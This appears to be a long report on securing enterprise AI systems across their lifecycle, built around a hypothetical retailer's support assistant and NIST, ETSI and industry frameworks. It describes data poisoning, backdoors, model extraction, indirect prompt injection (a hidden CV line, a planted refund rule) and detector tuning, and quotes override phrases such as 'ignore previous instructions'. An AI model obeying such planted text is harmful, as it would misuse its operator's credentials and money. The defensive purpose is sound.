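# Integrating AI-specific threat detection and mitigation into enterprise security across the AI lifecycle

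## AI systems in a company and the security controls around them

Enterprise AI security protects a company's AI systems, whether built or bought, from people who want to misuse them, disrupt them or steal from them. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because an AI system is software that runs on servers, holds passwords and depends on other people's code. But a model's behaviour also depends on its training data and the text it receives in use, and an attacker who can change either may not need to break into anything. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional attacks come mainly through network endpoints, operating systems and user credentials, while attacks on machine learning come through training data, a model's learned parameters and the inputs it receives while running.

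Most measures against these attacks cover a single stage of an AI system's lifecycle, and their findings often stay with the team that runs them instead of reaching the people who monitor the whole company for attacks.

### A support assistant

A hypothetical retailer puts an AI assistant on its website to deal with customers. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists first contact with customers among the uses of AI that organisations need to secure. The retailer pays an outside supplier for a model it does not own and sends text to the supplier's servers.

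A customer tells a retailer's AI assistant that a kettle arrived broken. The retailer's program assembles a prompt, the full text sent to the model. It contains the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, and passages that a search found in internal documents such as the returns policy. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, here the payment system's refund function. If it returns a tool request, the program carries it out with the assistant's own credential, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. This loop makes the assistant an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps and uses tools to act on other systems.

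### Five stages in the life of an AI system

The lifecycle of an AI system has five stages: planning and purchase, data and training, testing and release, operation and maintenance, and retirement. These are close to the phases in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, which are design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

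During planning and purchase, the company documents the system's purpose and risks, chooses a model and a supplier, and decides which other systems the AI may access. ETSI requires all of this, including due diligence on outside providers and permissions no wider than the system's function needs. At this stage, the retailer decides whether its assistant may issue refunds and, if so, up to what amount.

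The data and training stage produces datasets and a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers of large models usually train first on huge amounts of internet text and then fine-tune on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. A company that buys a model skips most of this but still shapes the result by writing the system prompt, sometimes fine-tuning on its own examples, and building the document collection that the assistant searches. The standard requires developers to record how they obtained public training data and to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they pass on. A hash is a file's short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file.

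The company produces test results and an approved version during testing and release. The ETSI standard requires an organisation to test a system before deploying it and to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use, so a supplier's own test report is not enough.

The system keeps changing during operation and maintenance, after everyone has approved it. The supplier updates the model, staff edit prompts and documents, and customers keep supplying new text. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The system also sends out telemetry, or records of its activity.

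When a company retires an AI system, it deletes the system's data and configuration or hands them to a new owner. For the retailer, these include the assistant's stored conversations, document index and refund credential. The credential has to be included because it would otherwise keep working after the assistant is shut down.

Other schemes divide the lifecycle differently. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, has only four stages (design, develop, deploy, operate) and no separate retirement stage. Its more useful feature is a table of 15 families of security control, 11 of which recur at every stage. Access control, for example, has to be done separately for the people who handle training data early on and for the accounts that query the model later.

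### The controls a company already has

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm to a system. Most large companies use at least the following controls.

Access management controls which people and programs may log in and what each may do afterwards. Its guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access needed for the task. Vulnerability scanning checks the software on a company's machines against lists of known flaws so that staff can fix any that it finds. Data loss prevention inspects outgoing email, uploads and file copies for material that should stay inside the company, often by searching for patterns such as the format of a card number. Endpoint detection tools run on laptops and servers, look for malicious programs and suspicious behaviour, and can cut an infected machine off from the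 network.

These tools send their logs to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across a company and raises alerts based on rules. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM also compares activity with a baseline of normal business, so it can flag events that match no known attack. A SIEM can analyze only the data it receives. If a company collects logs from 10 of the 12 servers that manage its user accounts, the other two are blind spots, and so is an AI assistant that sends no telemetry. The rules also need tuning, because lax rules miss real attacks and overly sensitive ones trigger so many alerts that tired analysts overlook the important ones.

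The alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks on a company and responds to them. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 article by David S for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a typical team of analysts who sort through alerts, engineers who run the tools and connect new projects to them, and sometimes specialists who study attackers. The article also notes that analysts from an outside firm may not know how a given project fits together. This problem is likely to be common with AI systems, which are also new to many in-house analysts.

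NIST (2024) sorts the aims of all this work into six functions in its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide for organisations of any size.

| Function | What the organisation does | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets security strategy, policy and responsibilities, and oversees them | Names who answers for the assistant and caps its refunds |
| Identify | Works out what it owns, whom it depends on and what the risks are | Lists the model, the supplier, the documents and the link to payments |
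| Protect | Puts safeguards in place | Restricts the assistant's credential and who can edit the documents |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Checks prompts, tool calls and refunds for anything odd |
| Respond | Contains an incident and acts on it | Switches off refunds and traces the conversations involved |
| Recover | Restores normal operation | Rebuilds a clean document index and brings the assistant back |

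The functions are not steps. An organisation governs, identifies, protects and detects all the time, and keeps itself ready to respond and recover. The framework lists outcomes and leaves the means to each organisation, and NIST states that it applies to AI systems like any other technology. Applying it is harder than that makes it sound. Megas and colleagues, whose draft goes through the functions one by one for AI, observe that the weaknesses of AI systems depend more on context than those of other software and are harder to predict, confirm and diagnose. Some lie in the model itself or its training data, which makes them difficult to fix even after someone has found them. (NIST is also writing control overlays, which fit its general catalogue of controls to particular kinds of AI system.)

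### Attacks, by the stage where they enter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker mounts it, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it misbehave or extract private information. With generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, the attacker may also want to get round the owner's restrictions on the system. The taxonomy leaves conventional attacks on the underlying machines to older classifications. Existing security controls mostly search for known signs of wrongdoing, such as a malicious program seen before or a run of failed logins. This works well against conventional attacks, which still matter to AI systems, but the attacks described below may leave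 neither sign.

Data poisoning mostly happens at the data and training stage. An attacker adds or alters some of the examples a model learns from to degrade it generally, change its answers to chosen questions, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. Developers gather text from many places, which gives attackers many openings. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. A malware scanner has nothing to recognise in a poisoned page, which is plain text, and the attacker never logs in to the developer's systems. Hashes can show that a page has changed since the publisher recorded it, but not that it was poisoned before then. According to the ETSI standard, poisoning is likely to be discovered after training, if at all. The retailer faces a smaller version of the problem during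 operation, since anyone who gets a document into the assistant's search index can influence its answers. Researchers have done this to similar systems with a single planted document.

Tampered model files enter a company with models made by others, either at purchase or during training. Malicious code in a file is easier to detect because scanners look for it. In model poisoning, the attacker instead alters the model's parameters, a vast quantity of numbers, none of them suspicious in itself. The model can behave normally until the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues accept that scanning model files addresses some supply-chain risks but conclude that detecting poisoned parameters requires new methods. They also cite backdoors that survived later fine-tuning and further safety training. The retailer cannot scan its model at all, since the model never leaves the supplier's servers.

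In an evasion attack, which happens while a model is in operation, the attacker makes small changes to an input that cause the model to give the wrong answer. The changes are often too slight for a person to notice. In well-known demonstrations, an image classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The taxonomy places evasion under predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. If the retailer used such a model to judge customers' photographs of damaged goods, a fraudster could alter a picture of an intact kettle until the model classified the kettle as broken. Ordinary controls would not flag the picture, because it is a valid image from a valid account. Foundjem and colleagues likewise note that the queries seem normal. Theoretical work has shown that detecting doctored inputs is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, so adding a special check for them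 is not an easy solution.

Model extraction also targets systems in operation, and it requires only the ability to send queries and read the answers, which any customer has. The attacker sends many queries and trains a substitute model on the answers, so that it behaves much like the original. Researchers have also used queries to recover one layer of the parameters of production language models. The same access can expose system prompts. For certain combinations of model and dataset, a handful of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of prompts. Each query is legitimate on its own, and the harm comes from the answers taken together. Data loss prevention looks for recognisable items, so it is not suited to detecting the copying of a model's behaviour. Limits on the number of queries help, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get round them.

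In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, to make it act against its operator's wishes. The attacker may type them directly into the chat or, in an indirect attack, plant them in a web page, email or document that the model will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. Prompt injection is harder to stop than SQL injection, the attack security staff tend to compare it with, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection almost completely because a database can keep commands and data in separate channels. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece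 of text from everything in the prompt, whoever wrote it, and David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. Blocking known bad phrases fails, as signatures do elsewhere, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" without limit, and malware scanners treat the attack as ordinary text.

The last threat is the abuse of an agent's credentials. The retailer's assistant holds a valid credential for the payment system, and an attacker who can steer the assistant, usually through prompt injection, can spend the retailer's money without having that credential. Vassilev and colleagues don't give this its own class. Their nearest is "compromising connected resources", which covers leaks from systems the AI can reach, and they discuss agent hijacking separately. David C treats the model as a "confusable deputy",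 a trusted go-between that a less trusted party can manipulate into using its powers on their behalf. The access management checks all pass, because the right program logs in with the right key and makes a request within its permissions. The pattern of requests may still stand out, such as thirty refunds to one account in an hour, and a SIEM with a baseline for refunds could catch that if it receives the refund logs. Attackers also tend to need several attempts, so failed tool calls can give an early warning that failed logins do not.

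### What counts as integrated

An *integrated measure* is a security measure that passes four tests. The definition is this report's own and comes from no standard.

1. It has an owner, a named person or team who answers for it when it fails or goes out of date.
2. It passes its evidence to the next stage, so that the people who run a system know what the people who tested it found.
3. It sends its alerts to the security team.
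4. It changes earlier stages when it finds something.

Suppose the retailer buys a runtime detector, a program that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions during use, and has it check documents for planted instructions before the assistant reads them. If the detector blocks a document and records this only in its own log, the customer is safe, but the document is still in the index, another application may read it, and nobody has asked who put it there. If the detector is integrated, the SOC receives the alert with the name of the document and the conversation that triggered it. Someone then removes the document, whoever runs the collection tightens the upload rules, and the testers add the attack to the set they run before the next release. Parts of this are already in the ETSI standard, which advises developers to share test findings with the organisations that deploy their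 systems and requires those organisations to keep logs for investigations. The four tests cover only connections, so a detector that misses most attacks can still pass all of them.

There are four views on where a company should put its next effort, and most companies act on a mixture of them. The first is to extend existing controls, because an AI system is still software with users, permissions and logs. The second is to add detection made for AI, because ordinary tools cannot distinguish a malicious prompt from a harmless one. The third is to secure data and models before release, because poisoning is hard to find and harder to undo once a model has been trained on the poisoned data. The fourth is to limit what an AI system can do when an attack succeeds, because attacks will get through despite any defenses.

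## The case for extending existing security controls

One reason to extend existing controls is that AI systems run on ordinary infrastructure. The retailer's support assistant is a program with an account, a network connection, some files and a supplier. The retailer already has rules for all of these, staff who apply the rules and auditors who check the results. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a web page for the agency's project to adapt its control catalogue to AI, argues that many organisations can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those they use for any software, because they already run the controls and have processes for planning and assessing them.

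A separate AI security programme would duplicate much of this work. The retailer would keep two inventories, hold two sets of access reviews and write two incident plans. The assistant's refund credential would fall under both programmes, and each team could assume that the other was checking it. An existing control already has an owner, and any alerts it raises reach the security team. It therefore starts with two of the four connections that an integrated measure needs. Surveyed companies also use their existing tools more than any other kind to protect AI.

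NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April working session, reports that public participants have consistently felt strongly that the agency should build on existing practice rather than create something new for AI. It gives the example that encrypting a model's parameters is no different from encrypting any other stored data.

Encryption is the easiest case for extending existing controls, because it protects a file whatever the file contains. To stop other attacks, a control must recognise things like a poisoned image, a planted instruction or a series of queries that together amount to theft, and an existing control does not gain that ability by being applied to a model.

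### How NIST builds an overlay

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Each control has a code with two letters for its family and a number. Some also have enhancements, which add a second number in brackets. For example, SC-07 is boundary protection, and SC-07(10) adds a requirement to prevent information leaks. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections from the catalogue for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The moderate baseline contains close to 300 controls and enhancements and is meant for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

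NIST (2026) explained how it builds an overlay from such a selection in an annotated outline for a January workshop, with predictive AI as the example. The authors do three things:

1. They map the attacks in NIST's 2025 taxonomy to the SP 800-53 controls that counter them.
2. They identify which of those controls the moderate baseline includes, and assume that the company already has them in place.
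3. They tailor the controls to a particular use.

Each entry also shows whether the control applies continuously or in particular lifecycle phases (model training, deployment, maintenance). Tailoring can reword a requirement, recommend a value that the catalogue leaves open, or add to the discussion, the explanatory text under each control. NIST chose to tailor controls for two uses, a model that forecasts equipment failures from sensor data and opens repair orders, and a model that screens job applicants' CVs. Both uses cover models running on the company's own machines and models running on a supplier's.

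The outline covers 11 controls in detail and lists 48 more candidates, from event logging to automatic voltage controls. It doesn't reword the requirements for any of the 11. For vulnerability scanning (RA-05), it recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. For the other ten, it only adds discussion. This suits a company that wants to keep its audited controls as they are, but an auditor who tests only the requirements could pass a company that has never examined its models.

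Six of the 11 controls are outside the moderate baseline that NIST assumes is in place. A company that had implemented that whole baseline would still have to introduce these six, which count as "existing" only because the catalogue already lists them.

### Three controls adapted to AI

Suppose the retailer also runs a predictive model that judges customers' photographs of damaged goods.

CM-02, baseline configuration, requires an organisation to document the approved configuration of a system and keep that record current, so that later changes are easy to notice. The control is in the moderate baseline, and NIST applies it to training and maintenance. The new discussion extends the record to machine learning frameworks and libraries, model architectures, data and pipeline configurations, and model configuration files. NIST links the control to targeted data poisoning and model poisoning.

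For the photograph model, the record would include a hash of the parameters, the version of the training set and the settings for resizing pictures. If an attacker swaps the model file, the next comparison shows an unapproved change, so the retailer can detect the swap without having to determine whether the new model is poisoned. The control is much less effective against poisoned data that arrives by an approved route. If the retailer retrains every month on new customer photographs, the training set is supposed to change, and the record cannot show which of the new pictures came from a fraudster. NIST includes "dynamic models" in the scope of the baseline but does not explain how to keep a baseline for a model designed to change. With a hosted model, the retailer can record only what the supplier discloses, which may be only a version name.

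A neighbouring entry, CM-04 on impact analysis, covers part of the gap. NIST warns there that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and extends the analysis to include that behaviour. This requires someone to run the model and compare its answers before and after a change, because a list of changed files doesn't show how the behaviour changed.

**SC-07(10), prevent exfiltration,** requires an organisation to stop information from leaving without permission and to test whether information can still get out. It is not in the moderate baseline. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance, reasoning that ordinary IT methods may be enough to prevent theft during training. After deployment, the model's algorithms, data structures and training data can leak through normal use of the application. The entry covers model extraction and several attacks that recover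 facts about the training data.

The testing part of this control transfers well. NIST suggests checking for "seeding", where an attacker enters data that helps to extract more information, and basing the frequency of tests on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system. The retailer's penetration testers could query the photograph model, train a copy on its answers and report how closely the copy matches the original. For prevention, NIST states that additional protections are needed but names none. Data loss prevention cannot provide this protection, because a model's answers are supposed to leave the network.

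**SI-04(02), real-time monitoring,** requires automated tools that analyse events as they happen. It is in the moderate baseline and applies continuously. Under the new discussion, the tools track every interaction with the datasets and algorithms used in training, and all activity around the deployed model. Automated methods then detect attempts at poisoning and evasion, as well as unusual activity that may mean someone is extracting information. The right staff receive alerts according to thresholds the organisation sets.

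The entry doesn't explain how to do this. A company's SIEM could do some of it, for instance by flagging an account that sends the photograph model 10,000 pictures in a night. That would help against model extraction, the only attack in the taxonomy that NIST links to the entry, although the discussion also mentions poisoning and evasion. A single doctored photograph would not stand out in the same logs.

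The outline does describe a method under SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, but this old technique can mislead when applied to AI. The outline proposes that systems parse incoming data for system commands, much as existing tools catch SQL injection. This is sensible for sensor readings. But NIST's other use case is CV screening, and the comparison with SQL injection does not hold for language models, as David C warned. A company that relied on this entry when screening CVs with a language model would filter for an attack that developers already know how to stop, but miss an instruction hidden in a CV.

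Defenders of the overlays can fairly reply that a control catalogue never names methods. SP 800-53 calls for malicious-code detection without specifying a scanner, which leaves room for better ones. Companies can buy mature products to meet that control, whereas finding poisoned parameters requires new methods, according to NIST's own taxonomy. Extending SI-04(02) would give a detector an owner, a place in the monitoring system and a route for its alerts, but the company would still have to find a detector that works.

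### Priorities in the Cyber AI Profile

The overlays adapt individual controls, while the draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues covers the broader outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It gives each of the 106 outcomes separate priority ratings for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Priority 1 (high) is for the most critical outcomes, which an organisation should typically address immediately, given its resources. Priority 2 (moderate) comes next. Priority 3 (foundational) is for outcomes that are generally important but less urgent, and Megas and colleagues stress that this does not mean low priority. They describe the ratings as subjective, and the ratings do not measure how hard an outcome is to achieve. Where they found nothing specific to AI, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

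The ratings for securing AI systems in the Detect function include these:

| Outcome | Priority | What the draft adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| DE.CM-01, monitor networks | 2 | Log AI traffic separately, so that staff can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event |
| DE.CM-03, monitor staff activity | 2 | Watch the use of internal and outside AI tools for leaks of sensitive data |
| DE.CM-06, monitor external service providers | 1 | Nothing specific to AI |
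| DE.CM-09, monitor hardware, software and running systems | 1 | Track actions that an AI system takes by itself; check inputs and outputs for attacks and odd behaviour |
| DE.AE-02, analyse suspicious events | 2 | Analyse events such as adversarial inputs to establish what happened |
| DE.AE-03, combine information from several sources | 3 | Nothing specific to AI |

The draft suggests that existing practice covers much of what is needed. For seven of the 11 Detect outcomes, it identifies nothing that AI changes when the aim is to secure AI systems. Those seven include all six outcomes at priority 3, such as passing information on suspicious events to the right staff and deciding when to declare an incident.

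The entry for DE.CM-06 states this view most boldly. It gives the item priority 1 because so many organisations depend on outside suppliers for AI, but lists no AI-specific considerations because the methods of monitoring those suppliers remain the same. This is true of much of the monitoring. The retailer should follow its AI supplier's outages, breach notices and audit reports just as it follows its payroll provider's.

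It is less convincing about the model itself. Payroll software will normally calculate the same wages after an update, but an AI supplier's update can change how the assistant responds to a planted instruction without causing an outage or breach to report. Routine supplier monitoring has no obvious counterpart to ETSI's advice to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The general remarks column in the same row of the draft contains a better idea, which is to log requests, responses and relevant measurements. Logging these and comparing the responses over time is already a form of AI-specific monitoring.

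The Respond table is also somewhat at odds with the many entries where standard practices apply. It gives priority 1 to finding the cause of an incident, and notes that complex attacks such as adversarial inputs may require new expertise, tools and methods. If analysts need new methods to explain an attack, they may well need new methods to detect it too.

The draft received more than 1,400 public comments. According to NIST, commenters found the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices" ambiguous, and some argued that language models carry risks that standard controls do not fully cover, including parameter extraction, prompt attacks and training data problems. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards that companies could have checked their systems against, covering telemetry, configuration and provenance records, agent privileges, and the tests a system must pass after recovery.

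NIST preferred the more modest wording "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is more exact because failing to identify a difference does not prove that there is none. But under NIST's preferred definition, the wording still means that the existing programme's activities are sufficient for AI systems. NIST did not choose an alternative that would have reminded organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, their connections, and the channels through which they produce output and act.

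NIST also preferred to drop the priorities altogether, because needs differ between hospitals, shops and power companies, other profiles use conflicting scales, and rankings of AI risks go out of date quickly. A low ranking could also make it harder for a security team to get money for an outcome its own organisation considers critical. Another option was to replace the priorities with a scale showing how far AI changes each outcome: minimal, significant or substantial. That scale would have been the most useful of the four options for a company deciding which controls it can extend and which need something new.

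### Companies without the baseline

The overlays save effort only for a company that already has most of the controls. NIST assumes a working risk management process, an organisation-wide security programme and the full moderate baseline, and individual entries require more. SI-04(02), for example, relies on monitoring tools that analyse all IT-related activity. Most large companies have gaps in their logs, and many smaller ones have no such tools. A private company may also have built its programme on a different standard, and would then have to match its controls to NIST's codes before using an overlay.

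NIST treats the assumption as provisional. It asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls to take as given and said it would revisit the matter. Keeping the assumption makes the overlays least useful to the companies that most need guidance, but assuming fewer controls would expand each overlay towards a complete security programme that repeats the catalogue.

The argument from existing staff has a similar weakness. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a later working session in May, says that managing AI assets takes different expertise from what traditional security professionals have, and that conventional methods do not capture how AI assets develop or where they come from. The staff who own an existing control would still own it after it is extended, but they may not understand what it now covers.

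### What the workshop asked for, and where the projects stand

NIST discussed both projects at the January 2026 workshop. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists themes including governance, the Profile's stability over time, how attackers can reach AI systems, consistent terms, specific guidance based on risk, and the use of AI in defence. According to a NIST blog post, participants supported the Profile but wanted more examples involving agents. They described testing AI systems as a common difficulty and left open who should be accountable for the results. They also asked for help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations, but wanted guidelines that were not too specific, since the technology changes fast.

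Those last two requests are in tension, but NIST can address both with a general Profile that can last and detailed overlays that it can revise. The agency responded to the comments with three online working sessions in April and May. One covered agents and zero trust, an approach in which no user or device gets access just for being inside the network. NIST also proposed publishing the Profile alongside the document as a spreadsheet that readers can sort and filter.

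The detailed half of the plan is late. NIST planned to release drafts of an introduction to the overlays and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, still had the January outline as the latest draft. The volumes that would fit the retailer's support assistant, on generative AI and agents, are due after the predictive AI volume.

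The page's title reflects an order President Trump signed in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Federal agencies must now use the new term and its abbreviation, SI. On 20 October NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS but left documents it had already issued unchanged, so companies will see both sets of names for the same work. SI is also the catalogue's existing code for the system and information integrity family, which includes SI-04(02).

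The Profile is now called the Cyber SI Profile. NIST had planned to release its initial public draft in 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the Profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". The proposals to drop the priorities and reword the standard phrase are therefore still proposals. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) places a third workshop and possibly a second public draft between the initial public draft and the final version. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) appeared in August 2026, 16 months after the April 2025 meeting it summarised.

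Attacks have changed since the January outline, which takes its attack codes from the 2025 edition of the taxonomy. In November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of a new edition, open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, with a new index for them, so the overlays will need more mapping.

### Extending controls without waiting

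A company can tailor the controls without waiting for more guidance, because the catalogue is finished and the outline's template is detailed enough to copy. This weakens the objection that guidance is slow. The retailer, for example, could note that indirect prompt injection enters through the document collection during operation, then choose the controls that apply. AC-06 (least privilege) would limit what the assistant's credential can do, CM-03 (configuration change control) would govern who can add documents, and AU-02 (event logging) would record every tool call.

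Two published frameworks give organisations more to start from. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released *SAFE-AI* in 2025. Like the overlays, it maps attacks on AI to SP 800-53 controls, but it starts from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. It suits an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 and wants to know which controls to re-examine for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the *AI Controls Matrix* in 2025, building on its matrix for cloud services. The *AI Controls Matrix* has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and does not depend on SP 800-53. It also marks which party should own each control, such as the model provider, the application provider or the customer.

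For the retailer, which rents its model, that division of ownership is probably more useful than another mapping. It gives the purchasing team a list of what to request from the supplier before signing, including some items that routine supplier monitoring would miss. Both frameworks share the main limit of NIST's overlays. They set out what a company should achieve but leave the company to find a detector that can tell a planted instruction from an ordinary sentence.

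## The case for detection tools made for AI

Most security tools cannot tell a planted instruction from an ordinary sentence because they do not judge what the text would lead an AI to do. Suppose someone adds a line to the retailer's returns policy stating that customers who mention a crushed box get a full refund without an order check. The line contains no code, sits in an approved document and could be a real policy. It is an attack only because it leads the assistant to grant refunds without checking orders.

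Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, write that attackers subvert AI systems "by corrupting their goals rather than their code". Cisco sells AI security products, but the argument does not depend on its authority. Other attacks, such as backdoors and model extraction, show up only in how a model behaves or how people use it. On this view, tuning the existing tools will not help, because they measure neither.

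In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rule-based part of an open-source detector, which searches for suspicious wording much as an existing filter would, on 8,276 attack prompts from three benchmarks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told a model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of those whose planted instruction contained no such keywords. A company that relied on similar rules would miss more than half of these less explicit attacks.

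### The AI Defense Matrix

Not every part of an AI system needs special tools. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, in *The AI Defense Matrix*, try to identify the parts that do. Yu had earlier created the Cyber Defense Matrix, a grid for sorting ordinary security products, and the new grid is its companion for AI. The six columns are the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, from govern to recover. The eight rows are classes of asset, which Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, describes as follows (two of them under new names):

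- **AI workload platforms:** the servers and software that train and run models
- **AI coding and orchestration tools:** coding assistants and agent software, with their plugins, settings and system prompts
- **AI-generated code:** programs, tests and configuration files that AI tools write
- **AI traffic:** the paths that carry prompts, tool calls and model downloads
- **AI model:** parameters, registries and the outside models a company uses
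- **Training data:** datasets for training and fine-tuning
- **Runtime AI data:** prompts, retrieved documents, conversation histories and agents' stored memory
- **AI agent identities:** agents as account holders, with their credentials and permissions

An asset gets a row only if defending it requires considerations, processes or tools specific to AI. Assets that a general approach protects well belong in the older grid. For example, securing a server that runs language models involves checking where the model files came from and isolating its GPU memory, and generic server hardening covers neither. In borderline cases, two assets share a row if the same team defends both with the same tools.

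These are the two rows that matter most for the retailer's assistant, in full:

| Function | Runtime AI data | AI agent identities |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies on prompts, document retrieval, stored memory and conversation history | Policy on agent identities, standards for authorising them, rules for delegated access |
| Identify | Inventory of document sources and of data the model can overshare | Inventory of agents and other non-human account holders |
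| Protect | Defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning, cleaning of retrieved documents, data loss prevention for AI content | Delegated access with limited scope, short-lived credentials |
| Detect | Odd prompts, attempts to bypass restrictions, leaks from retrieved documents, memory tampering | Monitoring of agents' behaviour, drift in what they have permission to do |
| Respond | End the session, isolate the document source | Revoke credentials, quarantine the agent, end the session |
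| Recover | Restore the document database and rebuild its index | Issue the agent a new identity |

The case for special tools is stronger for the runtime row than for the agent row. Much of the agent row is access management that companies already practise, such as short-lived credentials and revocation, though few companies have a baseline of normal behaviour for a program that chooses its own steps.

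Zeltser and Yu also list the rows they rejected. They left out "workforce AI tools", the chatbots and assistants that employees use, because the older grid already covers them. Data loss prevention has versions adapted to AI, but the controls mirror those for any other laptop or online service. They left out "service accounts and API keys" because an agent's credentials are inseparable from its identity and so belong in the agent row. The first rejection is more revealing, because an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot is probably what many managers picture when they hear "AI security", yet two leading advocates of AI-specific defence leave that problem to existing controls.

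Zeltser and Yu apply their main rule loosely in places. The AI model row includes models that a company rents, which require evaluating the provider, reading its documentation and keeping the version in use fixed. According to Zeltser and Yu, no traditional security tool addresses this. But purchasing teams evaluate other suppliers too, and recording an approved version is ordinary configuration management, as in NIST's CM-02. Three of the 48 cells contain the word "generic", including the one for restoring a platform after an incident. Zeltser said in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that the two were not certain they had grouped the assets correctly, and they ran a survey to find out.

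The matrix also has no lifecycle stages, so a company can use it to find that nobody checks its training data, but not that the people who checked the data never told the people who run the model what they found.

### Six kinds of tool

| Tool | What it inspects | What it misses | Main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | One piece of text at a time | Attacks spread over several messages | Operation |
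| AI gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | Traffic that takes another route | Operation |
| Data loss prevention for AI | Sensitive content in prompts and outputs | Secrets restated in other words | Operation |
| Posture management | The list of AI services and their settings | Misuse of a correctly configured service | Release and operation |
| Extraction monitoring | Many queries together | Copying that resembles normal use | Operation |
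| Agent baseline | Sequences of tool calls | Harmful actions within the normal range | Operation |

All six operate mainly after release. A company that focuses solely on detection therefore learns about a poisoned dataset or a badly chosen supplier only once the system is in use.

### Prompt-injection classifiers

A prompt-injection classifier is usually a small language model that its developers have trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for a free classifier, covers most of the process:

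1. The application sends a piece of text to the classifier before the main model receives it. For the retailer, this is a customer's message or a passage from a retrieved document.
2. If the text is long, the application splits it. Prompt Guard 2 accepts up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.
3. The classifier gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. In Meta's example, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a message that starts with "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000.
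4. The application compares the score with a threshold and blocks anything above it.

The threshold determines which inputs a detector flags. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for agents, uses a default of 0.5. A company can instead score a large sample of harmless inputs from its own traffic and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) applies the same 1% rule to three released detectors. A low false alarm rate matters because an agent handles far more harmless tool results than malicious ones.

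Long documents are more likely to trigger false alarms. If the application blocks a document whenever any segment exceeds the threshold, the chance of blocking a harmless document is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the false-alarm rate for one segment and *N* is the number of segments. At a rate of 1%, a document of ten segments has almost a 10% chance of a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates a 98% chance for a 2,000-word document that its detector divides into 402 windows. Reducing that to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 40,000 per window. These figures are approximate because the formula treats windows as independent. The retailer would need to set its threshold using whole documents like its own, because a threshold that suits chat messages could block most of its policy manual.

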